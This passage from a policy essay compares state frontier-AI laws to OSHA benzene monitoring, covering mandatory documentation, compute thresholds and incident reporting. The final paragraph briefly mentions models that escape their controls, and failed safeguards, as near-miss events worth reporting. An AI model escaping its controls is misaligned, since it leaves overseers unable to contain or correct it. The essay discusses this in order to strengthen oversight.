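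The state AI laws could give a future regulator evidence, as the examinations did for OSHA. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues present California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage their risks and giving government the means to verify their claims.

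Required records are useful even if nobody reads them right away. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues argue that mandatory documentation removes the option to leave dangers undocumented and gives companies a reason to look for problems. Such records would have helped the researchers who had to reconstruct workers' benzene exposure from old air samples.

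In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 policies that would generate evidence and found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. The state laws have since added several, including internal risk assessments and incident reports.

These laws still fall short of medical monitoring. Every employer measured benzene in parts per million, but each AI developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a regulator cannot easily compare results across companies. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

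The state laws may also miss important models. OSHA required monitoring at half the benzene limit to collect data before exposure became unlawful. The computing threshold in the state laws has a similar purpose, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how it can fail. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used less computation than the threshold, yet it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, regardless of model size. This would also cover risks not tied to a single model, such as theft of a company's research.

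Benzene harms workers gradually, so blood tests can reveal damage early, but a model that could help cause a pandemic may leave no sign of harm until the pandemic starts. Useful evidence would come from earlier events, such as blocked attempts to get weapons advice, failed safeguards, and models that escaped their controls without hurting anyone. The state laws mostly require reports after someone is hurt, but New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to collect reports of close calls and require the same tests of every large developer.
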